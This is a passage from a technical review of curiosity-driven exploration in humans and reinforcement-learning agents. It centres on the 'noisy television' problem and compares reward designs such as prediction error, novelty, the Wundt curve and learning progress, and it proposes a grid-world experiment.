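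Some people had a negative *a* and a *b* near zero, so they chose whichever families they were failing at, much like an agent rewarded for prediction error. After about 80 turns, they increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one. Only 35% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64% of the people whose choices depended mainly on progress, who were also less drawn to the random family. Some people therefore seem to be drawn to what they fail at and others to what they are making progress on, and the first group is vulnerable to noise.

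Measuring progress over 15 turns can also register progress where there is none, because a random guesser's accuracy varies by chance and the formula counts a change in either direction as progress. A pure guesser shows about 14 percentage points of apparent progress on average, compared with zero for someone who always gets a family right. A person who judged progress over so few turns would therefore find the random family more appealing than one they had mastered, even if they cared only about progress.

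### Staying while there is progress

Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, looked more closely at when people leave. Fifty-five adults played hide-and-seek with three cartoon characters. A character went behind a long hedge, the player clicked where it might reappear, and the character then revealed its position. Players could switch characters at any time and earned nothing for good guesses. Each character's hiding places were scattered around an average position that sometimes jumped. One character had a wide scatter and few jumps, another had little scatter and many jumps, and the third was in between.

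Players tended to stay with a character while their predictions were improving. When estimated learning progress was one standard deviation higher, the odds of leaving were about 12% lower. Novelty had no clear effect on when players left, but it strongly affected which character they chose next. A character that was one standard deviation more novel than its rival had 2.4 times the odds of being chosen next, compared with 1.3 times for the same difference in expected learning progress. The influence of novelty faded as the game went on.

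Players' errors didn't shrink with the most scattered character, and players liked that character least. This supports the learning explanation, but the character wasn't pure noise, since it hid around the same position for long stretches. Because the researchers wanted to study exploration, they excluded four people who never switched characters. The same rule would exclude an agent that got stuck on the noisiest character.

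In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found the same two influences in 102 children who played a similar game on a touchscreen. Children who cared more about learning progress learned better.

People who play video games for fun enjoy intermediate difficulty most, so their enjoyment follows an inverted U. Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025), in *Leveling up fun*, analysed players' votes on 7,994 levels of a puzzle game, 138,662 tracks of a racing game and 115,032 levels of *Super Mario Maker*. The pattern appeared in all three games, although players also liked the very easiest Mario levels. But a hard race track isn't random, and practice makes it easier. These data therefore show only that people dislike levels that are too hard for them, which both Berlyne's theory and the learning explanation predict.

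The researchers also ran an experiment that varied randomness directly. Ninety-eight people spent ten minutes with imaginary machines that produced numbers up to 100. They guessed the next number, saw the answer and, after at least three guesses, could move on to a new machine. They received three dollars however much they played. Each machine's numbers varied around a fixed average, with a variance of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. The machines therefore ranged from ones that mostly repeated the same number to ones that were close to random.

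People guessed most often at machines with a variance of 1. The design came from *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016). Brändle and colleagues write that people in that earlier experiment were less bored by numbers scattered around an average than by certain or completely random ones.

Coarse perception can't explain why people left the most random machines, because the screen showed every number and how far off each guess was. It's harder to choose between the other two explanations. Brändle and colleagues simulated a learner that estimates a machine's average and leaves once new numbers hardly change the estimate. This learner also stays longest at a middle variance, but the location of that peak depends on how much variance it expects at the start. The learning explanation is therefore about as flexible here as the Wundt curve, whose supporters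 can also move the peak.

How long people stayed is more informative. Once a player knows the average of a machine with a variance of 1, the next whole number still carries about 2 bits of surprisal, and further guessing won't reduce it. Such moderate noise could hold an agent with an inverted-U reward indefinitely. People may have liked moderate noise best, but they didn't get stuck on it. They averaged about eight guesses per machine across all the variances.

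People may also avoid heavy uncertainty to save effort. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants usually sampled the objects they knew less about. When they were highly uncertain about all the options, they switched to the better-known ones, which made their decisions faster and didn't harm their learning. Behaviour can therefore follow an inverted U because people can only process so much, even if they don't dislike surprise.

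### A maze with fifty random pictures

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a maze with something like a noisy television inside it. The maze had 61 locations, or "states", each shown on screen as a picture. Participants clicked one of three grey disks below the picture to move to another picture or, sometimes, back to the same one. Three pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs.

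Six of the other pictures formed a path to the goals. At each of them, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two traps, from which people had to return to the start of the path. The third disk usually did nothing, but at the fourth picture on the path it led into a region of 50 pictures. There, two of the disks led to another of the 50 pictures at random, and the remaining disk, always in the same position, led back to the path. The region contained no goals.

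Participants had to find a goal five times, and each find paid the amount shown. They knew that goals worth 2, 3 and 4 francs existed, but not where. The researchers arranged the last step of the path so that it practically always led to the same goal. The chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 200 million each time. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 could reach only the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal.

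After finding a goal once, participants with 2 francs could reasonably hope to double their payment by exploring further. Those with 4 francs had already found the best goal and could only lose time by looking elsewhere.

### Who kept going back

During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps but not the random region. The share of time they spent in that region rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half of the search to the second. If they had been getting bored with randomness, that share should have fallen.

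In the later searches, people with less valuable goals took longer and spent a larger share of their time in the random region. The 2-franc group's searches didn't get shorter over the four remaining rounds. Some members of the 4-franc group also kept exploring the region, even though they had no more money to gain from it.

Most of these people weren't simply lost. At the end, the researchers asked them to draw the connections between pictures on a sheet. Thirty of the 57 drew the whole path correctly, and at least 75% got any given link right. The sheet also included one picture from the random region, and 28% connected it to the correct place on the path. Half of those people had never made that move, so they must have worked out how the region was connected.

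The results probably understate how long some people explored. The researchers excluded four participants who seemed inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of steps in the later searches. Three were in the 4-franc group, which originally had 20 members. Inattention is a reasonable guess, but someone stuck in the random region would also have taken far too many steps.

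### Novelty, surprise or information gain

To find out what drew people to the random region, Modirshanechi and colleagues built simulated agents that combined the value of the money with one of three intrinsic rewards. The table gives the formula for each reward and what happens to the reward in that region.

| Intrinsic reward | Formula | In the random region |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −log (share of past steps spent at this picture) | Stays high, because 50 pictures share the visits |
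| Surprise | −log (probability of this picture, given the last picture and disk) | Stays high, because the next picture is random |
| Information gain | Change in the agent's estimated probabilities | Fades as the estimates settle |

The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this until everyone had been in a test group. The novelty model predicted people's choices best, overall and within each of the three groups. The information-gain model came second. The novelty model also most closely matched 43 summary measures of people's behaviour, such as how much time they spent in the region.

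Novelty and surprise are easy to confuse here because they have almost the same value inside the region. If an agent visits the 50 pictures equally often and goes nowhere else, each accounts for 2% of its steps and has a novelty of 5.6 bits. The surprisal of each random jump is also about 5.6 bits. The two rewards differ on the path, where each step is predictable. An agent that knows the path gets no surprisal there, so a reward for surprise alone gives it no reason to leave the region. But the longer it stays away from the path, the smaller the share of its past steps the path pictures make up, and the more novel they become. An agent that seeks novelty therefore goes back and forth between the region and the path.

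The same formula suggests that people may have been drawn to the region by its number of pictures rather than its randomness. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) compared simulated agents in many artificial environments and found that rewarding novelty was the best way to make an agent visit all locations equally often. In this maze, an agent that did so would spend 86% of its time in the random region, because that region contains 50 of the 58 non-goal pictures. It would spend just as much time in a region where 50 pictures always appeared in the same order, but the experiment had no such region for comparison.

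People sometimes choose a new option over a familiar one that is more likely to pay out. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv in which people chose between a familiar option that paid out half the time and a new one that past experience suggested would pay out only a fifth of the time. They chose the new option on more than 40% of trials.

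Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their model, which has 27 adjustable parameters, as a way of summarising thousands of choices, and write that they "cannot confidently claim" that it reflects how people actually decide. The model predicted just over 40% of individual clicks in the first search, when guessing would get 33% right, and over 60% in the last. The ranking of the three rewards is good evidence about which of these models fits best, but people could be following a rule that the researchers didn't test.

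### Changing channels and watching static

The result appears to contradict the common belief that people are not drawn to noisy televisions. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that exploring their maze was more like changing channels than watching static. People clicked to see what came next, and each click showed a picture they could recognise. The researchers compare this to scrolling through videos on social media. The task also resembles Burda and colleagues' version of the noisy television in which the agent had a remote control.

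The monetary rewards make the result harder to interpret. The 2-franc and 3-franc groups knew that better goals existed, and the random region was the largest unexplored part of the maze. It was sensible to look for the goals there, although the researchers think people did so too much. The 4-franc group had no such reason to explore the region, so its behaviour is the best evidence that something other than money drew people there. But the group had only 17 members, and only some of them kept exploring.

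Even their visits may not all have been deliberate. The researchers wanted everyone to see the random region at least once, so they linked it to whichever disk a person clicked first at the fourth picture on the path. Someone who habitually clicked the same disk would have returned there by accident. A lasting habit could explain some of these visits, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, since people who clicked purely by habit wouldn't have learned to avoid the traps.

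Participants also didn't know that the region was random. The researchers had told them beforehand that they couldn't reveal whether the maze involved chance. Someone who suspected a hidden order would have had a reason to keep clicking, even if they cared only about learning. The region had 100 combinations of a picture and a randomly jumping disk, so even 200 clicks would test each one only twice on average. A person who treated each combination separately would be like the viewer of static who thinks that every pixel has its own bias.

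The persistence of the 2-franc group therefore doesn't rule out the learning explanation by itself. The model comparison is stronger evidence against it, because the information-gain model also estimated the results of each disk separately and still fitted less well than novelty. The experiment counts against the strict view that only learning is rewarding. It fits better with the view that people dislike static because they can't see it in detail, since here they could tell the random pictures apart and kept looking at them. The result could also fit Berlyne's theory if people find 5.6 bits per picture moderately surprising. But the researchers recorded clicks and didn't ask how pleasant the region was, so people may have explored it without enjoying it.

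Gruaz and colleagues suggest that studies of human curiosity disagree partly because the best way to explore depends on the environment. The studies here also differed in how much novelty came with the randomness. The random monsters kept choosing between two foods that players had already seen, and people without a goal chose these monsters no more often than chance. People expecting a test did favour them, but the researchers had told those people to learn about all four families. The most random number machines produced ordinary numbers, and players made fewer guesses at them than at machines with a variance of 1. The maze combined randomness with 50 distinct pictures, and people kept returning to it. This pattern suggests that novelty drew people back to the maze, and that randomness without novelty has little appeal to people who haven't been told to learn.

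Two changes to the maze would test that idea. Putting the 50 pictures in a fixed order would keep the novelty but remove the randomness. Having the disks jump at random between only four pictures would keep the next picture unpredictable, though all four would soon become familiar. If novelty attracts people, they should keep exploring the 50 ordered pictures and quickly tire of the four random ones. If they like unpredictability for its own sake, they should do the opposite.

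## Experiments with agents rewarded for surprise or moderate novelty

Modirshanechi and colleagues had to infer from people's clicks what drew them to the random pictures. With an artificial agent, the experimenter writes the reward and so knows exactly what the agent is rewarded for. Experiments can then show how badly noise distracts the agent and whether a reward that peaks at moderate novelty protects it.

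### Predicting only what the agent can affect

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress, but Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. They kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the agent predicts. It should predict only things it controls or things that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, and ignore everything else, such as leaves moving in a breeze.

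Their curiosity module uses three networks. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. An inverse model predicts which action the agent took between two successive images from their features, and its errors train the encoder. A forward model predicts the features of the next image from the agent's action and the features of the current image. The agent's reward is still the squared prediction error, but it is now the forward model's error on the features instead of the error on the whole image.

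Suppose the agent stands at a window and turns left. The window frame shifts to the right in the picture, so its position helps the inverse model predict that the agent turned. The leaves outside flutter in the same way whatever the agent does, so they don't help with that prediction, and the encoder isn't trained to keep them. If the features leave out the leaves, the leaves add nothing to the forward model's prediction error, and the agent gets no reward for watching them.

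Training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping noise, but it doesn't penalize it for doing so, so some noise may get into the features anyway. The features may also leave out things that matter to the agent, such as the other driver's car, because they don't reveal which action the agent took. Burda and colleagues later listed this omission as a possible drawback of the method.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, where the agent scored only by finding a vest. An episode ended when it found the vest or after 2,100 steps. Starting in a room 270 steps from the vest, an agent without curiosity failed to learn the task, while curious agents that predicted either features or raw pixels learned it. They then covered the same 40% of every image with white noise. The agent that predicted features still got a perfect score, but the one that predicted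 pixels did much worse.

The features evidently filtered out noise that the agent couldn't influence. But the noise filled the same part of the image in every room, so the agent couldn't approach it or walk away from it, and the test doesn't show that an agent can resist being drawn to noise. The noise covered about 700 pixels of each 42-by-42 image, and the errors on that many random pixels add up to nearly the same total at every step. The pixel-predicting agent therefore received an almost constant bonus, which may have masked the differences between familiar and unfamiliar rooms. The bonus also gave the agent a reason not to find the vest, because finding the vest ended the episode.

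Only the feature-predicting agent reached the vest from the hardest starting room, 350 steps away. It did so in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since the researchers ran each method three times.

The same reward also produced something like boredom. With no reward from the game, an agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* When the researchers continued its training on the third level, it reached a point it couldn't get past. It could already predict everything before that point, so its reward fell to almost nothing and its play got worse. Prediction-error reward therefore resembles the left side of the Wundt curve, where too little surprise is dull, but it doesn't fall when surprise is high, as the right side of the curve does.

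### Curiosity in 54 environments

In 2018, Burda and colleagues used the same kind of reward in 54 environments and gave the agents no points for doing well. The environments included 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a juggling task, a walking robot, two-player *Pong* and two mazes. The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive. The agents avoided dying anyway. Death sends a player back to the start, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well.

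Agents that predicted the kind of features Pathak used scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those that predicted features from a network with fixed random weights did so in 70%. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, so an agent looking for surprise also scores points. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than agents that acted randomly.

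In *Pong*, two curious agents kept their rallies going for so long that the game software broke down and the background colours began to change at random. This made the display noisy, but the game had also stopped responding to the players, so we can't tell whether the agents would have chosen to watch the noise.

Burda and colleagues suggested that curious agents often score points because game designers arrange for progress to bring new sights. They saw no agents drawn to noise in the games, but the games contain little randomness, so they had to add some to study the problem.

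### A television with a remote control

The agent started in the room furthest from the goal in a nine-room maze. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received one point for reaching the goal. Agents rewarded only for the goal never found it. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television, along with an action that changed the channel at random.

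The television drastically slowed learning, both for agents that predicted Pathak's features and for those that predicted random ones. With long enough training, the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently in some runs. The point for reaching the goal may have helped some agents leave the television, because it competed with the reward from watching it.

The published comparison shows how often agents reached the goal but not how long they stood at the television, so it is indirect evidence that the television attracted them. Noise could also have slowed learning by making the reward harder to learn from, as it may have done in *Doom*.

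Pathak's features fail when the agent has a remote control because the screen then reveals the agent's actions. If the channel has changed, the agent must have pressed the button. The inverse model can detect that change only by comparing the features before and after, so an encoder that processes one image at a time has to record which channel is on. The forward model then has to predict the new channel. It receives the button press as input but can't predict which channel will appear, so its error stays high however long it trains. With 16 equally likely new channels, each press produces 4 bits of surprisal.

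The only information the inverse model needs from the television is whether the channel changed. An encoder given several frames together could record only that, and the forward model could predict it perfectly from the button press. However, the training doesn't push the encoder toward this shorter description. Pathak and colleagues had expected their agent to receive no reward for inherently unpredictable states, but their argument holds only if the agent's actions don't trigger the unpredictability. Random features are vulnerable simply because nothing trains them to leave out any kind of noise.

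In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in other environments. They built grid mazes of four and six rooms in which an otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. An agent that received prediction-error reward visited more states than one without curiosity when there was no noise, but it visited far fewer when the noise was available. The number of states visited measures exploration directly, unlike the time taken to reach a goal.

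They also added a button to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the next image of the game with random photographs. An agent using Pathak's features did well without the button but badly with it. The 2017 test had shown that these features can filter out a large patch of static, so the agent did badly here because it could control the noise, not because the noise was strong.

### Traps that nobody built

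By watching recordings of a curious agent, Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a noise trap already in the Atari game *Bank Heist*. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks, dropping dynamite and avoiding the police. Each time the car enters or leaves a maze, the banks move to new random positions. The curious agent kept driving in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

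This trap could not be seen from the game score. A bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car and earned the agent points, so the agent's score rose even as it covered much less of the maze. Burda and colleagues had measured their Atari agents by points, and by that measure this agent was a success. Other games could contain similar traps that no one has noticed.

An agent with a short memory can also get stuck when nothing in its world is random, like Schmidhuber's digit-counter with pi. Suppose a lamp repeats the sequence red, red, blue, blue. A model that uses only the current colour can't distinguish the first red from the second, or the first blue from the second, so its best prediction is always a probability of ½ for each colour. Its surprisal stays at 1 bit per step, as it would for a fair coin. A model that also uses the previous colour soon predicts every step, and its surprisal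 falls to zero.

Memory would let an agent predict the lamp and stop being drawn to it, but nothing would make the coin predictable. An agent without memory can't tell from its reward which problem it has, because its error stays at 1 bit in both cases.

### Design agents with a preferred level of novelty

Agents with an inverted-U reward come from separate research on design and creativity. Wu gives the full formula for the two S-shaped curves in Saunders and Gero's program:

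H = R_max / (1 + e^(−ρ_R(n − n_R))) − P_max / (1 + e^(−ρ_P(n − n_P))).

Here n is novelty. R_max and P_max are the largest possible reward and punishment, and ρ_R and ρ_P set how steeply each rises. The reward reaches half its maximum at n_R and the punishment at n_P, so setting n_P higher than n_R makes the punishment start at a higher level of novelty.

For example, if novelty runs from 0 to 1, with R_max = 1, P_max = 1.5, n_R = 0.3, n_P = 0.7 and both slopes equal to 20, a completely familiar pattern has a value of almost zero. The value is 0.5 at a novelty of 0.3, about 0.96 at 0.5 and 0.25 at 0.7, and falls to about −0.5 at 1. The most novel patterns are unpleasant only because the punishment can grow larger than the reward. If both had a maximum of 1, the value at a novelty of 1 would be close to zero and the agent would be indifferent. Sun and colleagues also give aversion the higher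 maximum in their version of the curve.

Saunders and Gero's program kept a self-organising map, a grid of cells that each store a typical image and adjust it as similar images arrive. According to *Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems*, the program measured the novelty of a new image by its pixel-by-pixel difference from the closest stored image.

The agent in *A Curious Design Agent* (2001) searched for patterns drawn by a simulated Spirograph, a toy that traces loops with geared wheels. The agent made smaller changes to the settings when it was finding more novelty, so it concentrated on regions with varied patterns. *Designing for Interest and Novelty* (2001) describes an agent that explored how crowd behaviour affects the performance of doorways.

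In *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001), a group of agents searched for interesting artworks, showed them to each other and rewarded the agents that found them. Each agent preferred a certain degree of novelty, and the experiments examined how searching for different degrees affected the artworks and the agents' social organisation.

These projects aimed to study creativity, not to test whether the agents could tell random pictures from lawful ones. The Spirograph task had no noisy television, because its settings fully determine each pattern.

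We can still work out what static would do to their measure of novelty. Let black be 0 and white be 1, and suppose that a stored image has the value m at some pixel. A random frame is white there half the time, which gives a difference of 1 − m, and black half the time, which gives a difference of m. The average difference is

½(1 − m) + ½m = ½,

whatever the value of m. Each new frame of static therefore differs from any stored image by about half the maximum, however many frames the agent has seen. With 10,000 pixels per frame, even the closest of 100 stored images would usually differ by about 0.49.

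With the curve in the example, static would earn close to the maximum reward on every frame. If the designer applied the curve to surprisal instead, full static would lie far beyond the peak, so its reward would be low. Static could also earn a negative reward if the novelty curve peaked at 0.2. With squared pixel differences, the novelty of static would fall at first, but only to about 0.25. Whether the Wundt curve protects an agent from strong noise therefore depends on how the designer measures novelty and where the peak lies.

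### Game characters and robots that get used to things

*Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents* describes how Merrick and Maher's agents learn by trial and error. An agent first turns raw data into a description of its surroundings and of what has just changed. It then calculates novelty with a model of habituation and passes the result through the Wundt curve. The output is the reward from which the agent learns how to act. This reward is meant to keep the agent's attention on an interesting goal long enough for it to learn what to do.

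These agents measure the novelty of events, which are changes from one observed state to the next. For Merrick's robots, which can rearrange their own parts, an event is a change in what the robot senses. Wu explains that the game characters group similar events into clusters, and a layer of habituation units attached to the clusters produces the novelty value.

Clustering could make these agents better than the design agents at ignoring static. If every change from one random frame to the next fell into the same few clusters, the agent's response to those clusters would fade with repeated activation, even though no frame ever repeats. The agent would then lose interest in static, much as a person does who sees only grey fuzz. But if static activated hundreds of clusters in turn, the response to each might have time to recover before its next activation. The novelty of static could then settle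 near the peak of the curve and keep the agent watching.

Wu reports that curiosity made the game characters' behaviour more varied and complex. Variety and complexity are sensible measures for a game, where characters with fixed routines soon seem lifeless. But they can't rule out a noise trap, because an agent reacting to a stream of random events may also behave in varied and complex ways. The score in *Bank Heist* couldn't rule one out either.

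*Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents* also describes plans for a virtual meeting room that uses curiosity to select which examples of its occupants' behaviour to learn from. People are less predictable than a Spirograph, but the room is meant to demonstrate the benefits of curiosity, not to compare how it responds to random and orderly behaviour. None of the accounts of Merrick and Maher's agents reports a test with random input.

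### A classifier without the curve

Qiong Wu and Chunyan Miao proposed a general scheme with two curiosity functions. One measures an input's level of stimulation, using any of Berlyne's collative variables. The other uses the Wundt curve to convert that level into boredom, curiosity or anxiety, which affects what the agent learns and does.

The classifier they built from this scheme, a small neural network that learns to sort labelled examples, didn't use the curve. It scores each example for novelty, uncertainty, surprise and conflict. If novelty, uncertainty and surprise all exceed fixed thresholds, the network gains a neuron. If surprise and conflict are high but novelty is low, it loses one. Otherwise, it adjusts its existing connections. An example must be surprising enough to change the network's structure, but there is no upper limit on surprise, so these rules have no equivalent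 of the right side of the Wundt curve.

Wu compared the classifier with three others on eight standard datasets, including measurements of irises and wines. It had the highest overall accuracy on seven of them, though some margins were small. It classified 99.05% of the 105 test irises correctly, while the next best classifier got 98.10%, a difference of one flower. These tests show that the rules work on ordinary data, but they didn't include deliberately random labels. Such labels could cause trouble because a random label on an unusual example looks like new knowledge. The network's prediction would have low confidence and often be wrong, and the network might add a neuron that doesn't help it classify anything else.

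Wu's book lists the effect of the Wundt curve on an agent's performance as an open problem. It puts the curve in the same category as information gain and learning progress because all three are supposed to avoid both boredom and anxiety. But Wu doesn't include the curve among the rewards that filter out noise, which are error reduction, information gain and improved compression.

### The missing test with moderate noise

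As of 2026, no one appears to have tested an agent with an inverted-U reward on moderate noise. The experiments above that included noise used rewards without a peak, and their noise was strong, covering 40% of an image, half of an observation or a whole game screen. The prediction that an inverted-U agent will settle on noise at its preferred level is therefore supported only by mathematics.

The test would need little computing power. An experimenter could use a grid world, as Bhaskara and Wang did in their 2026 comparison of curiosity rewards, and put a screen in each of six rooms. At every step, each screen would show a symbol drawn uniformly at random from its own set. The table gives the rewards for two groups of agents, one with the curve s(4 − s)/4, which peaks at 2 bits, and one with the curve s(8 − s)/16, which peaks at 4 bits.

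| Symbols in the set | Surprisal per step after learning | Reward if the peak is at 2 bits | Reward if the peak is at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 1 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0 | 1 |
| 64 | 6 bits | −3 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 8 bits | −8 | 0 |

If the prediction is right, agents with a peak at 2 bits will settle at the screen with 4 symbols, and agents with a peak at 4 bits will settle at the one with 16. Comparing the two groups helps rule out unrelated reasons for staying at a screen, such as its distance from the starting point, because a preference with such a cause wouldn't change when the experimenter moved the peak. The experimenter should also shuffle the screens between rooms from one run to the next.

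A third group of agents should receive surprisal itself as the reward. They ought to settle at the screen with 256 symbols. If they don't, the agents are probably too poor at finding rewards, and the inverted-U agents' failure to get stuck would not be evidence that the curve protects them.

A seventh room could show 16 symbols in an order that follows a learnable rule. At first, the screen would be as surprising as 16-symbol noise, but its surprisal would fall to zero as the model learned the rule. Agents whose reward peaks at 4 bits should leave the room for the noise as this happens. An agent rewarded for learning would have a reason to stay until it had learned the rule, and no reason to move to noise whose probabilities it already knew.

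The experimenter would have to apply the curve before rescaling the reward. Burda and colleagues divided their rewards by a running estimate of how much the total reward varied, which made training more stable. When the reward is proportional to surprisal, this changes only the size of the reward. But if the experimenter rescaled surprisal before applying an inverted U, each screen's position on the curve would keep changing, and a screen that began well beyond the peak could move to the peak. The experimenter would also need to check the trained model's surprisal at each screen, since a poor model could make a screen seem noisier than it is.

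The main measurement should be the share of time an agent spends in each room after its model has stopped improving, because time spent there earlier could reflect ordinary learning. The experimenter should also count how many rooms the agent still visits.

A second version could replace the screens with a wall of random black and white pixels and let the agent choose how many to look at. An agent whose reward peaks at 4 bits of surprisal should narrow its view to four pixels, even if it starts with the whole wall in view. If the experiment used Saunders and Gero's pixel-difference novelty instead of surprisal, an agent whose curve peaks near one half would have little reason to look away from the full wall.

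## Experiments with agents rewarded for learning

An inverted-U reward only keeps an agent away from noise whose surprise lies far from the peak. A reward for learning should work against noise of any strength, because an agent that already knows the noise's probabilities learns nothing from seeing more of it. Schmidhuber proposed such a reward in 1991, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) still counts a reward derived from the system's own improvement among the four defining features of computational curiosity. Learning is harder to measure than prediction error, which an agent can calculate after every step. The agent has to estimate how much it has learned, and a bad estimate can make the noisy television attractive again.

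### Measuring improvement

The most direct reward for learning compares the model's error before and after a training step:

reward = error before training − error after training.

The result depends on which observations the agent uses for the comparison. For example, an agent might predict tosses of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, using a model that already makes the best possible prediction, 0.5. If each training step moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest toss, a head raises it to 0.55 and reduces the squared error on that same head from 0.25 to 0.2025. The agent receives a reward of 0.0475, and it will keep receiving similar rewards for as long as it tosses the coin. On a fresh toss, though, the new prediction misses by 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability, so the rewarded training step has increased the model's average squared error from 0.25 to 0.2525.

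Schmidhuber's compression theory avoids this mistake because it compares the old and new models on the whole record of past observations. A model that shifts towards one toss does worse on the others. But an agent that rechecks its entire history after each of 35,000 steps has to calculate more than 600 million errors.

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, discuss how old the old model should be. If it is only a few training steps old, the agent may give up on something hard that it is learning slowly. If it is very old, the agent keeps being rewarded for progress that has since stopped. Storing many past copies of a large network takes too much memory, so Kim and colleagues kept a single old model and moved it 0.05% of the way towards the current one at each training step, which kept it about 2,000 steps behind.

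Kim and colleagues put their agent in a simulated room, where it turned to watch spheres. Some spheres stayed still, some moved back and forth, some wandered at random, and others behaved like animals or people, for example by chasing each other. In rooms with a mixture of these, they found that their agent learned faster than all the agents they compared it with for seven of the eight kinds of lifelike behaviour they tried. But they plotted only the best five of each method's ten runs, which makes any method that sometimes fails look better than it is.

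### Novelty as a substitute

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, considered rewards for improvement too expensive for large experiments. They kept prediction error but gave the agent something to predict that contains no randomness. One network, the target, has random weights that never change, and it converts each observation x into a list of numbers. Another network, the predictor, learns to reproduce that list:

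reward = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖².

The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so the predictor can learn it. The predictor's error should be high mainly for observations unlike those it has trained on, so the reward measures novelty.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a dungeon and rarely scores, the method's agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 400 for agents rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation. Burda and colleagues used "sticky actions", meaning that the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random. Because of this noise, the prediction-error agents couldn't tell near a doorway whether their next step would take them through, so they ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

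Random network distillation can still be vulnerable to noise, because its fixed target removes randomness from the answer but not from the observations. An agent with this reward should lose interest in the 50 random pictures in Modirshanechi and colleagues' maze once its predictor has learned them. But a screen of static practically never shows the same frame twice, so the predictor may keep meeting unfamiliar frames. In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' grid mazes, the method explored well without noise but poorly with it.

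### Disagreement among several models

In 2019, Pathak and colleagues proposed training several models and rewarding the agent where their predictions differ:

reward = variance of the models' predictions.

The agent's reward is the variance of several models' predictions. Untrained models make different guesses about an unfamiliar corridor, so the agent goes there. As the models train on noise, their predictions should all converge on the same average. If each model sees its own *n* tosses of a fair coin, the variance of their estimates is about 0.25/n. The reward is about 0.025 after ten tosses and 0.00025 after a thousand, while the squared prediction error stays near 0.25. Disagreement fades in proportion to 1/n, the same rate as information gain.

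Large networks don't always converge like this. Kim and colleagues report that their models never settled on a single answer when the material was complicated, so the agent could still get stuck on noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that agents rewarded for disagreement between models coped with the noise in their grid mazes. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the method failed when a button replaced the next image with random photographs, and did even worse when the button produced random pixels. They suggest that the method fails when the noise can take very many forms.

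The models also often converge on the same outputs too early, as Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) note in *Curiosity in Hindsight*. An agent would then lose interest in something that none of its models had learned.

### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept a single model but gave it two outputs. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts the variance, which is how large a squared error to expect. The agent's reward is

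reward = squared error − η × predicted variance,

where η sets how much of the variance to subtract. To learn the variance v, the model minimises

squared error / v + λ log v.

A small v increases the penalty for errors, but a large v adds a penalty of its own. If λ is 1, the best v equals the average squared error. For a fair coin, v settles at 0.25, and the average reward is zero if η is also 1.

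Noise that trapped ordinary curious agents in the grid mazes hardly affected this agent. It also outperformed every rival in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* when the button produced random photographs. But its performance depended heavily on λ. In the mazes, with λ at 1, it found 85 new states without the noise and only 5 with it. With λ at 0.1, it found 100 without the noise and 92 with it. In theory, a λ of 0.1 makes the predicted variance ten times too large, so the agent escaped only when its designers set it to overestimate the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that most entries in these mazes' observations are empty, which makes the network tend to predict little or no variance.

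The variance output learns from the model's current errors, including those on things it has not yet learned to predict. If the variance output adapts faster than the prediction, the agent will treat a learnable corridor as noise and leave. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent most needs them.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

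Jarrett and colleagues found a way to avoid estimating the amount of noise. They give the example of someone who bets that a hidden die will show a six, and loses. The person couldn't have predicted the loss, but someone who knows the rules can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five, which made the loss certain. That person understands the game completely and would learn nothing from another bet.

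Their agent uses one network to look at each outcome and summarise whatever was unpredictable about it. Another network tries to rebuild the outcome from the previous state, the action and this summary. The reward is

reward = w × rebuilding error + dependence of the summary on the state and action,

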